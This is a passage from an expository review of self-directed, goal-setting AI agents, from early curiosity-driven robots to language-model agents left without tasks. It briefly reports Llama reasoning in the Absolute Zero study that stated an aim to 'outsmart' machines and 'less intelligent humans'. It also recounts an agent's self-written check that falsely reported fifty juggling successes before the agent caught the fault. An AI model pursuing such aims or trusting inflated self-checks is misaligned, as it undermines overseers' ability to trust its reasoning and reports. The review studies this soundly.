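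The system typically chooses 70% of its goals by picking a region according to interest and then a random goal inside it. Another 20% are random goals from the whole space. For the last 10%, it picks a region by interest and sets a goal close to the one it handled worst there. It can also count every point the hand passes through as a goal reached. This is the same idea as hindsight relabelling, applied to the choice of goals as well as to the movements.

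Baranes and Oudeyer tested this on a simulated arm with 15 joints, in a goal space more than nine times the area that the arm could reach. The system had no initial information about where that reach ended. It first set goals close to the arm's resting position, then for a while set nearly all of them out of reach. This happened because the early regions were coarse, and some large, mostly unreachable ones included a small reachable area where the arm had already done well. As the arm failed elsewhere in these regions, their average competence fell, which the formula counts as interest. These failed attempts led the system to split the regions along the boundary of the arm's reach, and from then on most of the goals were reachable.

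Baranes and Oudeyer then compared four methods on 100 reachable test positions, with 15 runs each. When the goal space was 100 times larger than the reachable area, SAGG-RIAC was the only method that learned efficiently, while an arm that chose goals at random spent most of its time on impossible ones. But at 400 times the reachable area, SAGG-RIAC did worse than an arm that moved its joints at random. They conclude that a person still has to give the robot at least approximate limits for its goals.

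### Learning to use a tool

Forestier, Portelas and colleagues then studied whether a robot could discover that one object is useful for moving another, in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017, final version 2022). They put a humanoid robot in front of two joysticks. The right joystick controls a smaller robot, which can push a tennis ball around an arena. The ball turns on a light if it rolls fast enough and makes a sound if it hits the edge. The setup tracks 15 things, and the robot can't affect eight of them, including two other robots that move at random. The program doesn't mark the joysticks as tools.

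Each object has its own goal space, the set of paths along which it might move. The robot first chooses an object, mostly by learning progress, and then a random path for it. To attempt the goal, it searches its memory for the movement whose result came closest and repeats that movement with a small change. If the goal is to move the ball, it changes only the part of the movement after the ball started to roll. Otherwise, a random change early on could make the hand miss the joystick, and the robot would learn nothing about the ball.

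The robot rarely sets exactly the same goal twice, so it measures progress by comparing a result with its result on the most similar earlier goal. It does this in only one attempt in five, when it repeats its best movement without any random change. In the other four, it experiments with random changes, which could themselves cause a bad result.

The researchers compared this robot with several others. They divided the space of positions for each object into cells and counted the share that each robot reached. These are the median percentages:

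| Object | Random movements | Goals for the ball only | One goal space for all objects together | Object chosen at random | Object chosen by progress | Order set by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left joystick | 4.7 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Right joystick | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
| Small robot | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Light | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
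| Sound | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

A robot that practised only with the ball was no better at moving it than one that waved its arm at random. Practising with other objects helps because practice with each one makes the next easier to find. Random movements hit the left joystick about 2.9% of the time. When the robot practised with the left joystick, it hit the right one in 3.3% of attempts, and when it practised with the right joystick, it moved the small robot in 23%. The same pattern appeared in a *Minecraft* world where an agent has to find a pickaxe, break some blocks with it and push a cart behind them. Random policies never moved the cart in 800,000 episodes, but agents that practised the earlier steps first did.

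The table shows a smaller benefit from learning progress than one might expect. Choosing objects by progress beat choosing them at random, but only slightly for the small robot and the ball. In the first version of the study, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) ran three trials of 5,000 attempts for each method, each lasting about ten hours, and found the two methods about equally good. Choosing by progress helps more when there are many objects the agent can't control. In a simulated world where ten of the fifteen objects were beyond the agent's control, it raised the median coverage for a magnetic stick from 36% to 61%.

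Dividing the goal space by object made a much bigger difference. The robot with one goal space for everything hardly moved the joysticks, although it also lacked the method of changing only the later part of a movement. The engineers supplied the division into objects and the system that tracked them, but the robot worked out its own practice order, which was about as good as the one the engineers designed.

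Reaching many positions during practice is also easier than reaching a given one on request. When researchers asked the *Minecraft* agents that chose goals by progress to push the cart to 1,000 specified positions, the median agent managed 11% of them, while agents that had practised only with the cart managed none.

### Goals as images

These robots stored movements in a memory and looked up the nearest match. Colas and colleagues note that such methods often generalise poorly and can't easily work from raw images. Since about 2018, researchers have combined goal exploration with deep reinforcement learning. In this approach, a neural network represents the policy and can find patterns across millions of attempts.

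One result is that the agent can learn its goal space. In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018), the agent uses observations of another agent for this purpose. Other systems use the agent's own camera. A network learns to compress each image s into a short list of numbers, φ(s), from which a second network can reconstruct the picture. The agent picks such a list as its goal z_g, and earns

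R_g(s) = −α × distance(φ(s), z_g),

where α is a scaling factor. For the arm, a goal might be a picture of the red block in the far corner, and the reward rises as the view from the camera comes to resemble it. No engineer has to define the coordinates of a block, or tell the arm that there are blocks.

Images also show things that the agent can't change. If the goal image has sunlight on the table, the arm will never match it at night. Some researchers therefore train the agent to measure similarity only in the aspects of the scene that it can control. Others define distance as the number of steps needed to get from one state to another.

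In 2019, Cédric Colas and co-workers presented CURIOUS, which kept hand-made goals but trained one network to handle several kinds of them. The agent controls a simulated arm, and its goals are grouped into modules, such as reaching a point, pushing a cube and stacking one cube on another. Within a module, a goal is a set of target coordinates. The agent tracks its average progress in each module and practises more where the absolute change is largest. Using the absolute value is especially useful because a single network can lose an old skill while learning a new one, and the agent returns to a module when its performance there falls.

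### Where goal exploration runs out

A hand-made goal space can contain impossible goals. Forestier and colleagues give the example of a robot that tries to move a ball 100 units when the ball can only move within a square 10 units wide. A hand-made space also limits the agent to the goals its engineers included, and the table-top coordinates, for example, left out towers.

A learned goal space only partly loosens this limit. The network that proposes goal images has learned from images the agent has already seen, so its proposals stay close to them. Colas and colleagues write that this "drastically limits exploration and the discovery of new behaviors". For example, an agent that has never seen one block on top of another is unlikely to propose an image of a tower. Describing goals in words is one way around this, because the agent can recombine words into goals it has never encountered.

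An agent can also run out of goals to learn. Once the arm has mastered the whole table top, its learning progress is zero everywhere and it can only choose at random. Learning progress gives it no basis for preferring a new kind of goal, even if it could invent one.

Very large goal spaces can have the opposite problem. In the joystick experiment, the robot's interest in moving its own hand stayed high throughout. Forestier and colleagues attribute this to the enormous number of paths a hand can follow, all about equally easy to learn. The robot could have kept improving at new hand movements for a very long time, because learning progress measures whether a skill can be learned, not whether it is useful.

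Agents that share an environment face a further difficulty when a goal requires them to cooperate. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, give the example of doors that open only when two agents each bring a key. If both agents choose independently from ten equally likely goals, they pick the same one only a tenth of the time. The rest of the time, an agent that wants the door open usually fails because of its partner's choice, and it can't see what its partner was trying to do. In the experiments, pairs that chose independently never mastered the full range of goals. In other pairs, one agent, selected at random, chose a goal and sent a signal before the other chose. These agents learned what the signals meant from their own rewards alone, and did as well as pairs given the same goal by a central program.

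### Measuring progress over thousands of goals

An agent can easily keep a three-goal table up to date. With 25,000 goals, testing each goal once takes 25,000 attempts, and the agent has to repeat the tests to see any change. If it relies on its ordinary practice instead, 500,000 attempts spread evenly give it only 20 per goal, too few to tell real progress from chance variation in its success rate.

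Engineers have usually dealt with this by sorting goals into groups and measuring progress for each group, but the goals have to be grouped correctly. If a group mixes easy goals with impossible ones, its average gives little information about either, and practice in one group may improve performance in another without the agent detecting it.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, train the agent to predict its own success rate. The agent is a small language model that acts in a text world and receives its goals as sentences. A second copy of the model reads a goal and outputs an estimate, C(g), of the probability that the agent will achieve it. It learns from the results of recent attempts. The system also keeps older versions of this estimator, and calculates progress as

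LP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_past(g)|.

Because the estimator is a language model, it can learn that "grow lion" and "grow tiger" are similar. A success with one then raises its estimate for the other, even if the agent has never tried it. The agent first chooses all its goals at random, then gradually shifts towards choosing by progress, until only one choice in five is random.

The test world, Little-Zoo, contains furniture, plants and animals. The agent can pick things up, grow plants with water, feed plants to herbivores, and feed herbivores to carnivores. A goal consists of an instruction and a starting scene. Of the 25,000 goals in the experiments, 80% were impossible, for example because the scene had no water, and only 25 (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore.

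Within 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% on every type of goal. No other method did so without groups of goals defined by experts. An agent that kept a separate record for each goal never learned to grow carnivores. An agent with expert-defined groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, but the experts had helped it considerably by putting all the impossible goals into a separate group.

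Gaven and colleagues also checked the estimates on goals the agent had never seen. MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for expert groups and 0.53 for separate records, which start every new goal at zero. MAGELLAN's estimates were least accurate for the rarest and hardest goals, those involving carnivores, where the error was 0.30.

In another test, the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training. When the agent was still learning about carnivores, MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals as promising and did about as well as expert groups. When the agent had mastered the easy goals and was making no progress on anything, MAGELLAN had no advantage over separate records, and expert groups found the next learnable goals sooner. Better measurement therefore helps an agent continue learning the kind of goal it is already making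 progress on, but it doesn't help much with finding the next kind it can learn. Gaven and colleagues used a model with only 248 million parameters in a small, controlled world, and advise against generalising their results to real-world learning.

### Watching the agent instead of its score

Success rates can also fail to show progress that an observer would see. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a team of simulated soldiers in the strategy game *StarCraft* that gained a clear advantage in numbers and then lost the battle to a single remaining enemy. Its win rate was 0%, the same as that of a team that did not know how to fight. A rule based on changes in the win rate would have rated the battle as not worth practising.

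Their method gives a video of the battle to a model that can interpret both video and text, and prompts it to select the team's next training task. The model selected the same battle again, and the win rate rose to about 80%. Across the benchmark, the method produced better training sequences than methods based on numerical scores or the same model without the video. The model is small and freely available, and generating its recommendations took about 1% of the training time.

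This replaces a formula for progress with the model's judgement about what would be interesting to try next, based on what it has learned from human data and the instructions in its prompt. The soldiers choose nothing, so the system counts as autotelic only if the video model is part of the agent. The model has to pick from the battles that the benchmark provides. If it suggests any other, a separate program replaces it with the closest match.

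## Goals invented in language

An agent whose goals are images rarely proposes one that looks unlike anything it has seen. Words are easier to rearrange into new goals. With fifty words, made up of ten verbs, ten colours and thirty kinds of object, an agent can form 3,000 goals such as "lift the green cup". Once it has seen each word in a few sentences, it has the vocabulary to form the remaining goals.

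A sentence can also leave details unspecified. A picture of a red block in a cupboard fixes the position of everything else in view, while "put something red in the cupboard" allows any red object in any light. A sentence can describe a sequence, such as closing the window after watering the plant, which no single picture can show.

An agent can easily describe new goals by recombining words, but it still has to work out whether it has achieved a goal that nobody has described to it. Researchers have used trained networks, language models and ordinary computer programs to check this.

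### Swapping words

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces an agent called IMAGINE. It acts in a flat simulated world where each scene contains three objects, such as a dog, a cactus and a sofa. The agent can move around, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow. Animals grow when it brings them food or water, but plants grow only when it brings them water.

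Nobody gives the agent instructions or rewards. A second program acts as a parent. It makes sure each scene contains the objects the agent's chosen goal requires, and afterwards describes what the agent did in short sentences like "grasp red cat". The agent stores these sentences as possible goals and uses them to train a network that checks whether a scene matches a sentence. This network becomes the agent's reward function.

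To invent a goal, the agent looks for two stored sentences that differ by one word. If it has stored "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, and can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Once it starts inventing, it draws half its goals from these new sentences. The rule doesn't check whether a goal is possible, so it also produces goals like "grow red lamp", and the agent spent some of its time trying to feed furniture. Only about 45% of the invented goals were achievable.

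The parent program never mentioned growing plants. Before the agent began inventing goals, researchers tested it on growing a plant, and it brought food and water equally often, as it would for an animal. After it started setting itself this goal, its reward network gave a reward only when it brought water, and the agent gradually switched to water.

Agents that invented goals succeeded 76% of the time on goals that the parent program had never described, compared with 51% for agents that didn't invent goals. Random strings of words brought no such improvement. The benefit also depended on the design of the policy, because an agent can't learn much from a new combination of words if it can't combine the corresponding skills. IMAGINE's policy processes each object separately with the same network, which makes it easy to transfer a skill from one object to another. With a policy that took in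 the whole scene at once, success fell to 15% with invented goals and 17% without them.

IMAGINE's language had only three verbs, and the program that played its parent used a fixed grammar. Sigaud and colleagues credit IMAGINE with creating goals that the parent did not mention, but add that an agent limited to such simple sentence patterns is not fully proficient in language.

### Language models that propose and judge

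In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) replaced both the parent program and the word-swapping rule with ChatGPT. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a text-only kitchen, where it reads descriptions and issues commands, such as opening the fridge, for 25 steps at a time.

The language model does three jobs. After each episode, it reads the transcript and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, which is hindsight relabelling in words. Before an episode, it reads the previous transcript and up to 60 goals the agent has already mastered, and combines two to four of these goals into a harder one. For example, it proposed a meal of roasted potato and fried apple, and broke it down into dicing and frying the apple, slicing the potato, and cooking the potato in the oven. It also judges which goals the agent reached.

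LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes, while a comparison agent worked from a fixed list of 69. The count overstates the variety, because some descriptions, such as "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple", describe the same act. The harder goals the model composed were all recipes of some kind, which Colas and colleagues attribute to the limited kitchen setting.

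Much of the variety also came from the people who wrote the examples in the relabelling prompt. When the researchers replaced the 11 simple examples with 11 more elaborate ones, such as using the oven for the second time, the goals became much more diverse. Adding the goal generator had increased diversity only slightly.

The researchers checked the model's verdicts on 100 transcripts and found that it missed about 9% of real successes and accepted about 9% of failures. With hard goals, these error rates can make most of the recorded successes false. If an agent succeeds in five of 100 attempts, the model will recognise four or five of the successes and also accept about nine of the 95 failures, so roughly two-thirds of the recorded successes will be false. LMA3 was especially exposed to such errors because it learned by storing the shortest sequence of commands that had apparently worked.

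*Voyager* (2023) applied a similar idea to *Minecraft*. It prompts a language model for the next task, giving it the player's health, inventory and surroundings, along with the tasks completed and failed so far. The model chooses each task based on an ultimate goal that a person wrote into the prompt, which is to "discover as many diverse things as possible".

These systems are now mostly of historical interest, although later ones divide the work similarly. In SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent for three-dimensional video games, one Gemini model sets tasks, a second carries them out and a third scores the result. The acting model sees only the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) prompts the task setter for tasks that are probably achievable from the current situation. The scoring model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50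 counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

The team tested this in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that the agent had never trained on. Over successive rounds, the agent's scores rose above 50 across a whole set of tasks and exceeded human players' scores on some of them. The researchers had fixed the tasks in advance to study improvement separately from task-setting, so the result is evidence about learning from the model's scores but provides little evidence about the quality of the tasks it proposes. The agent also trained on the same scores used to measure its progress, and the team had checked and adjusted the scoring instructions against human preferences on only a small set of recordings. The team also reports that the full system, with generated tasks, learned new skills in an unfamiliar environment, and it demonstrates self-improvement in photorealistic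 worlds generated by another model.

Proposing tasks in a game is much easier than doing them. Two Gemini models that had not been trained on game actions completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in the games and research environments used to train SIMA 2.

### One model sets problems and solves them

An agent can avoid relying on a language model to judge its solutions if it sets itself only problems that a program can check. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to write and solve programming puzzles, with no puzzles or answers from people.

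Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list, the input is [1, 2, 4] and the output is 6. The model can practise on this in three ways. It can predict the output from the program and the input. It can look for an input that makes the program produce the given output, and any input that works is accepted, such as [6]. Or it can write the program from a short description and several inputs and outputs. The checker then also tests the program on hidden examples, so a program that merely memorises the visible ones will fail.

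When the model acts as proposer, it sees some of its earlier puzzles and has to write a different one. Python runs the proposed program twice, rejects it if it crashes or gives two different outputs, and records the correct answer. The model then attempts the puzzle several times as solver. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

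The solver simply earns 1 for a correct answer. (Both roles also lose points for badly formatted output.)

Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for puzzles that the solver rarely gets right. If the solver makes eight attempts, a puzzle it solves once earns the proposer 0.875, one it solves four times earns 0.5 and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. The proposer gets nothing for a puzzle that the solver always or never solves. *R-Zero*, which Huang, Yu and colleagues published later in 2025, has no program to check answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Its reward is 1 − 2|s − ½|, where s is the share of attempts that give that answer, so the reward is highest when half of them do. Without the checking program, the system can work on problems outside programming, but it may train on a mistake that the attempts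 share.

Both formulas measure difficulty rather than learning progress, so they can reward puzzles that the solver gets right only by chance. An agent that practises whatever it achieves about half the time has the same problem. For example, if a puzzle asks whether a digit deep in a very long calculation is odd, a solver that can't do the calculation will guess right about half the time, and the proposer will keep earning a reward for it.

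The training nevertheless improved the models on standard tests. These are average percentage scores before and after:

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
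| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

The models practised only on code, but the Qwen models improved most in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on problems that people selected. All of these models had learned from human text and code before the experiment, so "zero data" describes only the last stage of their training.

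In a separate test, the full method raised another 7-billion-parameter model's score from 39.8 to 46.8. Learning to set good puzzles contributed only a small part of this gain. When the researchers prompted the model to write puzzles but trained it only to solve them, it still reached 45.4. Removing the earlier puzzles from the proposer's prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8, so variety in the puzzles apparently mattered more than the reward for difficulty.

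Zhao and colleagues also found disturbing passages in the Llama model's reasoning, one of which gave the aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. A few such sentences don't establish that the model was pursuing that aim, but they show that a checker that looks only at answers can leave the reasoning unexamined.

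### Borrowing a sense of what is interesting

An agent that can describe its goals in words has far more learnable goals than it could practise, and most of them are dull. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly different patterns because each new pattern still offers some learning progress.

Many researchers have tried to write a formula for what makes a task interesting. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents end up exploiting such formulas, for instance by producing many trivial variations to satisfy a measure of novelty. They instead ask a language model which tasks are interesting. People often write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on that writing should have learned the distinction even if nobody can define it.

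OMNI first weights each task by the agent's learning progress. A language model then takes a list of the tasks the agent already does well and predicts which others people would find interesting to learn next. The system multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. If "collect seven pieces of wood" and "make a pickaxe" show equal progress and the model labels only the first as boring, the agent will practise making a pickaxe a thousand times as often as collecting the wood.

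One test of OMNI used a simplified two-dimensional version of *Minecraft* with 15 tasks the researchers considered interesting, 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone, both here and in two other environments. But the researchers had made the boring *Minecraft* tasks by changing the numbers in the interesting ones. Recognising "collect seven pieces of wood" as a variation on "collect wood" is much easier than telling a promising new idea from a worthless one.

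Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed the fixed list of tasks. Their system asks a language model for a new task in words, then has it write the program for a simulated world, including the reward function and a test of success. A second request to the model checks whether the task is interestingly different from the most similar ones in the archive. If so, a simulated robot trains on it. (The researchers also see such generated worlds as a route to general AI, the subject of a later section.)

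In one run, after the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system set it a bridge with both. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. The robot completed 16 tasks in that run and failed six. Fifty people in a study agreed with the automatic tests of success 72.7% of the time, so a fair number of tasks in the archive are probably mislabeled.

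These people were not asked whether the tasks were interesting. Faldor and colleagues showed that removing the request for interesting tasks made the results less varied, as measured by the spread of task descriptions and code. Their other main measure counts tasks that are learnable, solved and interesting, but a language model is used to classify tasks as interesting, so neither measure tests whether people would find them interesting.

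### What people choose

Goals that people invent can be elaborate. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2025), Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to make up single-player games in a simulated room, such as throwing balls into a bin, and to say how to score them. The researchers then wrote each game as a program that computes a score from a record of play. The score can depend on the order of events as well as on where things end up. They also built a system that generates new games. Human evaluators could not tell the generated games from the human ones when both were of the same general kinds.

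In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler kind of choice, which let them compare people and models directly. They used data from 175 people who had played a game about brewing potions. Each of the six potions had a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. On each of 144 turns, the player chose a potion, tried a recipe and found out whether it was right. Some recipes contained hints about others. The players then took a surprise test on all six potions. They had not been offered anything for learning the recipes.

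The researchers gave a text version to five language models and ran each one 50 times. One of them, Centaur, had special training on psychology experiments to make it behave like a human participant. The averages were:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
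| Correct recipes in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Same potion as on the previous turn | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Variety of potions chosen (entropy) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

Entropy is 0 if a player always picks the same potion and about 1.79 if the player picks all six equally often. A score of 1.67 corresponds to an even spread over about five potions, and a score of 0.12 corresponds to using little more than one.

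GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept repeating it, so it did very well when it could choose its own goals and badly when the test covered all six recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stuck to one potion just as firmly but usually failed to find the recipe. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most similar to people and learned more than they did, although its runs varied less than people did. With all measures combined, each model was further from its nearest human than people were from their nearest neighbours.

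The differences mostly remained after changes to the experiment. GPT-5's entropy was 0.04 when it was asked to reason step by step and 0.08 when it was asked to act as a student taking part in the study. A later model, GPT-5.4, played the original game through a web browser and also differed from people on almost every measure. Molinaro and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently and that their results need to be confirmed in realistic settings. They also point out that matching human choices isn't always desirable, as Gemini's better score in the surprise test illustrates.

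Molinaro and colleagues present their findings as a warning to projects like OMNI, which assume that language models have absorbed human interests. The findings are good evidence against letting a model choose goals freely and treating its choices as a person's. They are weaker evidence against OMNI itself, because its prompt explicitly requests varied skills and a judgement of what people would find interesting. OMNI also weights tasks by learning progress. An agent that had already brewed a potion correctly a hundred times would make no more progress on it, so OMNI would rarely select that potion even if the language model still favoured it.

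In all 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite potion was the first one listed, and Gemini and Centaur also tended to prefer potions near the top. People showed no such preference. This matters for systems that ask a model to pick tasks from a list, because a model that judges tasks partly by their position would distort an agent's training even if it had a good sense of what people find interesting.

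## What language-model agents do without a task

Engineers built goal-setting into LMA3 and *Voyager*, which prompt a language model for a goal at a fixed point in the program. A coding assistant, which is a language model that can run commands on a computer, has no such step and is normally used to carry out people's instructions. The island experiment by Cloos and colleagues tested what such assistants do without instructions.

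### Thirteen agents on an island

The main experiment used thirteen copies of the assistant Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.7. Each had an island to itself for thirty hours. The island has flat-topped hills, the tallest called the Spire. It also has twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, all movable. The agent reads the position, size and colour of everything as text, and can move, stop, jump, and pick up, place and throw objects. As a surprise, the researchers made new cubes appear if the rock lands hard enough.

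The agent receives no score on the island. A program opens each session with the word "Begin", and whenever the agent stops, it gets a message to continue doing whatever it wants. Every hour the program clears the conversation and puts the objects back where they were. The agent keeps only a folder containing a diary, a file for knowledge and techniques, and any programs it has written. The researchers introduced the hourly reset because agents in longer sessions became less active and fell into idle loops.

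The agents started from identical conditions but soon began to behave differently. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire, either by stacking blocks against it or by using the rock as a step. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. It mostly laid out figures on the ground, a different one in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Some agents were also idle at times, answering each request to continue with a single full stop.

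### Signs of play

Cloos and colleagues compare this behaviour with four features that scholars have used to recognise play in people and animals.

- **Unnecessary rules.** Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and set out to hop all the way round without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation.** The same agent began by throwing and catching one block, then added new heights, timing rules and more objects until it was juggling.
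- **Make-believe.** Agent 10 arranged twelve blocks as a clock face. When the real time reached 16:00 UTC, it went to stand at four o'clock as the hour hand.
- **Activity for its own sake.** The agents set themselves goals that served no further purpose, and readily changed or dropped them.

Agent 10 also tried to juggle two blocks for as long as possible. It wrote a program that reported fifty successful cycles out of fifty in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The program had been grabbing each block again just after releasing it. The agent cancelled its record, added a delay and completed ten real cycles in about 31 seconds. It had set its own goal, chosen how to test for success and found the fault in that test, which is close to what engineers mean by an autotelic agent.

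The researchers had another language model, Claude Opus 5, score the first ten hours of each run for the four features without being told which model had produced it. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on each feature, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in between. The scores for the fourth feature are hard to interpret because the judge gave high marks to an agent that changed its plan partway, for example by turning a tower into a bridge, and an agent might do this without valuing the activity for itself. Cloos and colleagues present their account as a description of behaviour and leave open whether the agents enjoy anything.

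### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent a goal and one hour in a fresh copy of the island. Thirteen new agents with blank notes attempted the same goals. Both groups used the same model weights, so any benefit from experience had to come through the files.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours' experience | Agents with none |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
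| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar overall, and all built higher than 4 blocks |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so building more requires knowing about the rock. One inexperienced agent learned about it during the test. After building two towers, it concluded that it could build no more and started trying things it had not done yet. It carried the rock down from a plateau, noticed an extra cube, investigated, and used what it learned to build more towers.

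To find out which notes mattered, the researchers deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's files and ran five one-hour tests with and without those passages. Without its notes on the rock, Agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other goals did not change. Agent 1 had learned that a block goes much higher when thrown mid-jump. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable. These tests show that particular skills depended on particular passages, although they cover the notes of only three agents.

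The island's program adds 35% of the body's velocity to a thrown block. An AI coding tool included this rule when it wrote the program, and the researchers had not known that throwing in mid-jump would work. Six of the thirteen agents discovered it. Agent 1 expected a block thrown while rising to reach a height of about 26 units, but measured 32. It guessed that the block inherited some of its body's speed, and tested this by throwing while falling. If only the height of release mattered, the block should still go higher than one thrown from the ground, whereas inherited downward speed should hold it back. The block reached 16.3 units, compared with 19.6 when thrown from a standing position.

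The agents also recorded false beliefs. Agent 7 noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built significantly taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that a jump lifted it only about two centimetres, and advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. It saw this advice at the start of every later session, so it had little reason to make the climbing attempts that would have proved the advice wrong.

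The experiment compares agents that have experience with agents that have none. No group spent thirty hours practising assigned tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent learns more by choosing its own activities than by following a curriculum.

### Removing the curious character

The agents had some encouragement to explore. Their instructions began "You are a being living in your world", and a file called SOUL.md described them as curious, easily bored and fond of learning new things. The researchers therefore ran five more Claude agents without this file, and cut the instructions down to where the folder was and how to contact the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

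This is good evidence that the agents did not build towers and draw butterflies just because someone had described them as curious. But the five agents still had the templates for the two memory files, with their instructions to record durable and useful knowledge, and the system still prompted them to keep doing whatever they wanted. With so few runs, a moderate effect of the description could also have gone unnoticed.

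Changing the model made a much larger difference. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 received the full description of a curious character, but they did far fewer kinds of things. Each ran in coding software from its model's maker. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or working on their files. Apparently, Claude Opus 4.7 did not need the description to do many kinds of things, and the description was not enough to get the other two models to do so.

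### Other agents left to themselves

In a much larger study, agents usually produced nothing. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing plans. The folders contained problems the agents could have worked on, including gaps in the data and reviews awaiting a decision. In 1,800 runs the prompt was open-ended, for example "Do what you want." The agents nearly always read the records, but in 80% of these runs they wrote no file and carried on, often rereading the same records, until they reached the 50-turn limit or ran out of time. In 19% of the runs they produced a document or set themselves a task. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86% of runs.

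In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so some of the agents that the study counts as inactive might have asked a person what to do. Most of the models were also small or old by late-2026 standards.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent with a goal-setting step, using a small model, Qwen3-4B. They instructed it to be curious and to propose a task whenever the user gave none. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a prime-number checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. The researchers point out that such exercises are common in training data. The agent sometimes proposed a task it had already done because it had not recorded doing it. It could also find and read its own source code, but apparently did not recognise the code as its own.

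More capable models behaved differently in the experiments of Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. An agent could store notes and send messages to a human operator, but could do nothing else. Its prompt told it that it had no external task, could do what it wanted and had to choose what to explore. The 18 runs fell into three groups:

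- In seven, the agent set up a project and carried it through. One designed a search algorithm based on ants that leave warning scents, wrote a program to test it and looked for errors in the code.
- In four, the agent experimented on itself. One predicted what its first action in the next cycle would be, got it wrong and revised the experiment.
- In seven, the agent philosophised about its own nature.

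GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophised, and Grok 4 did each of the three behaviours once. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session.

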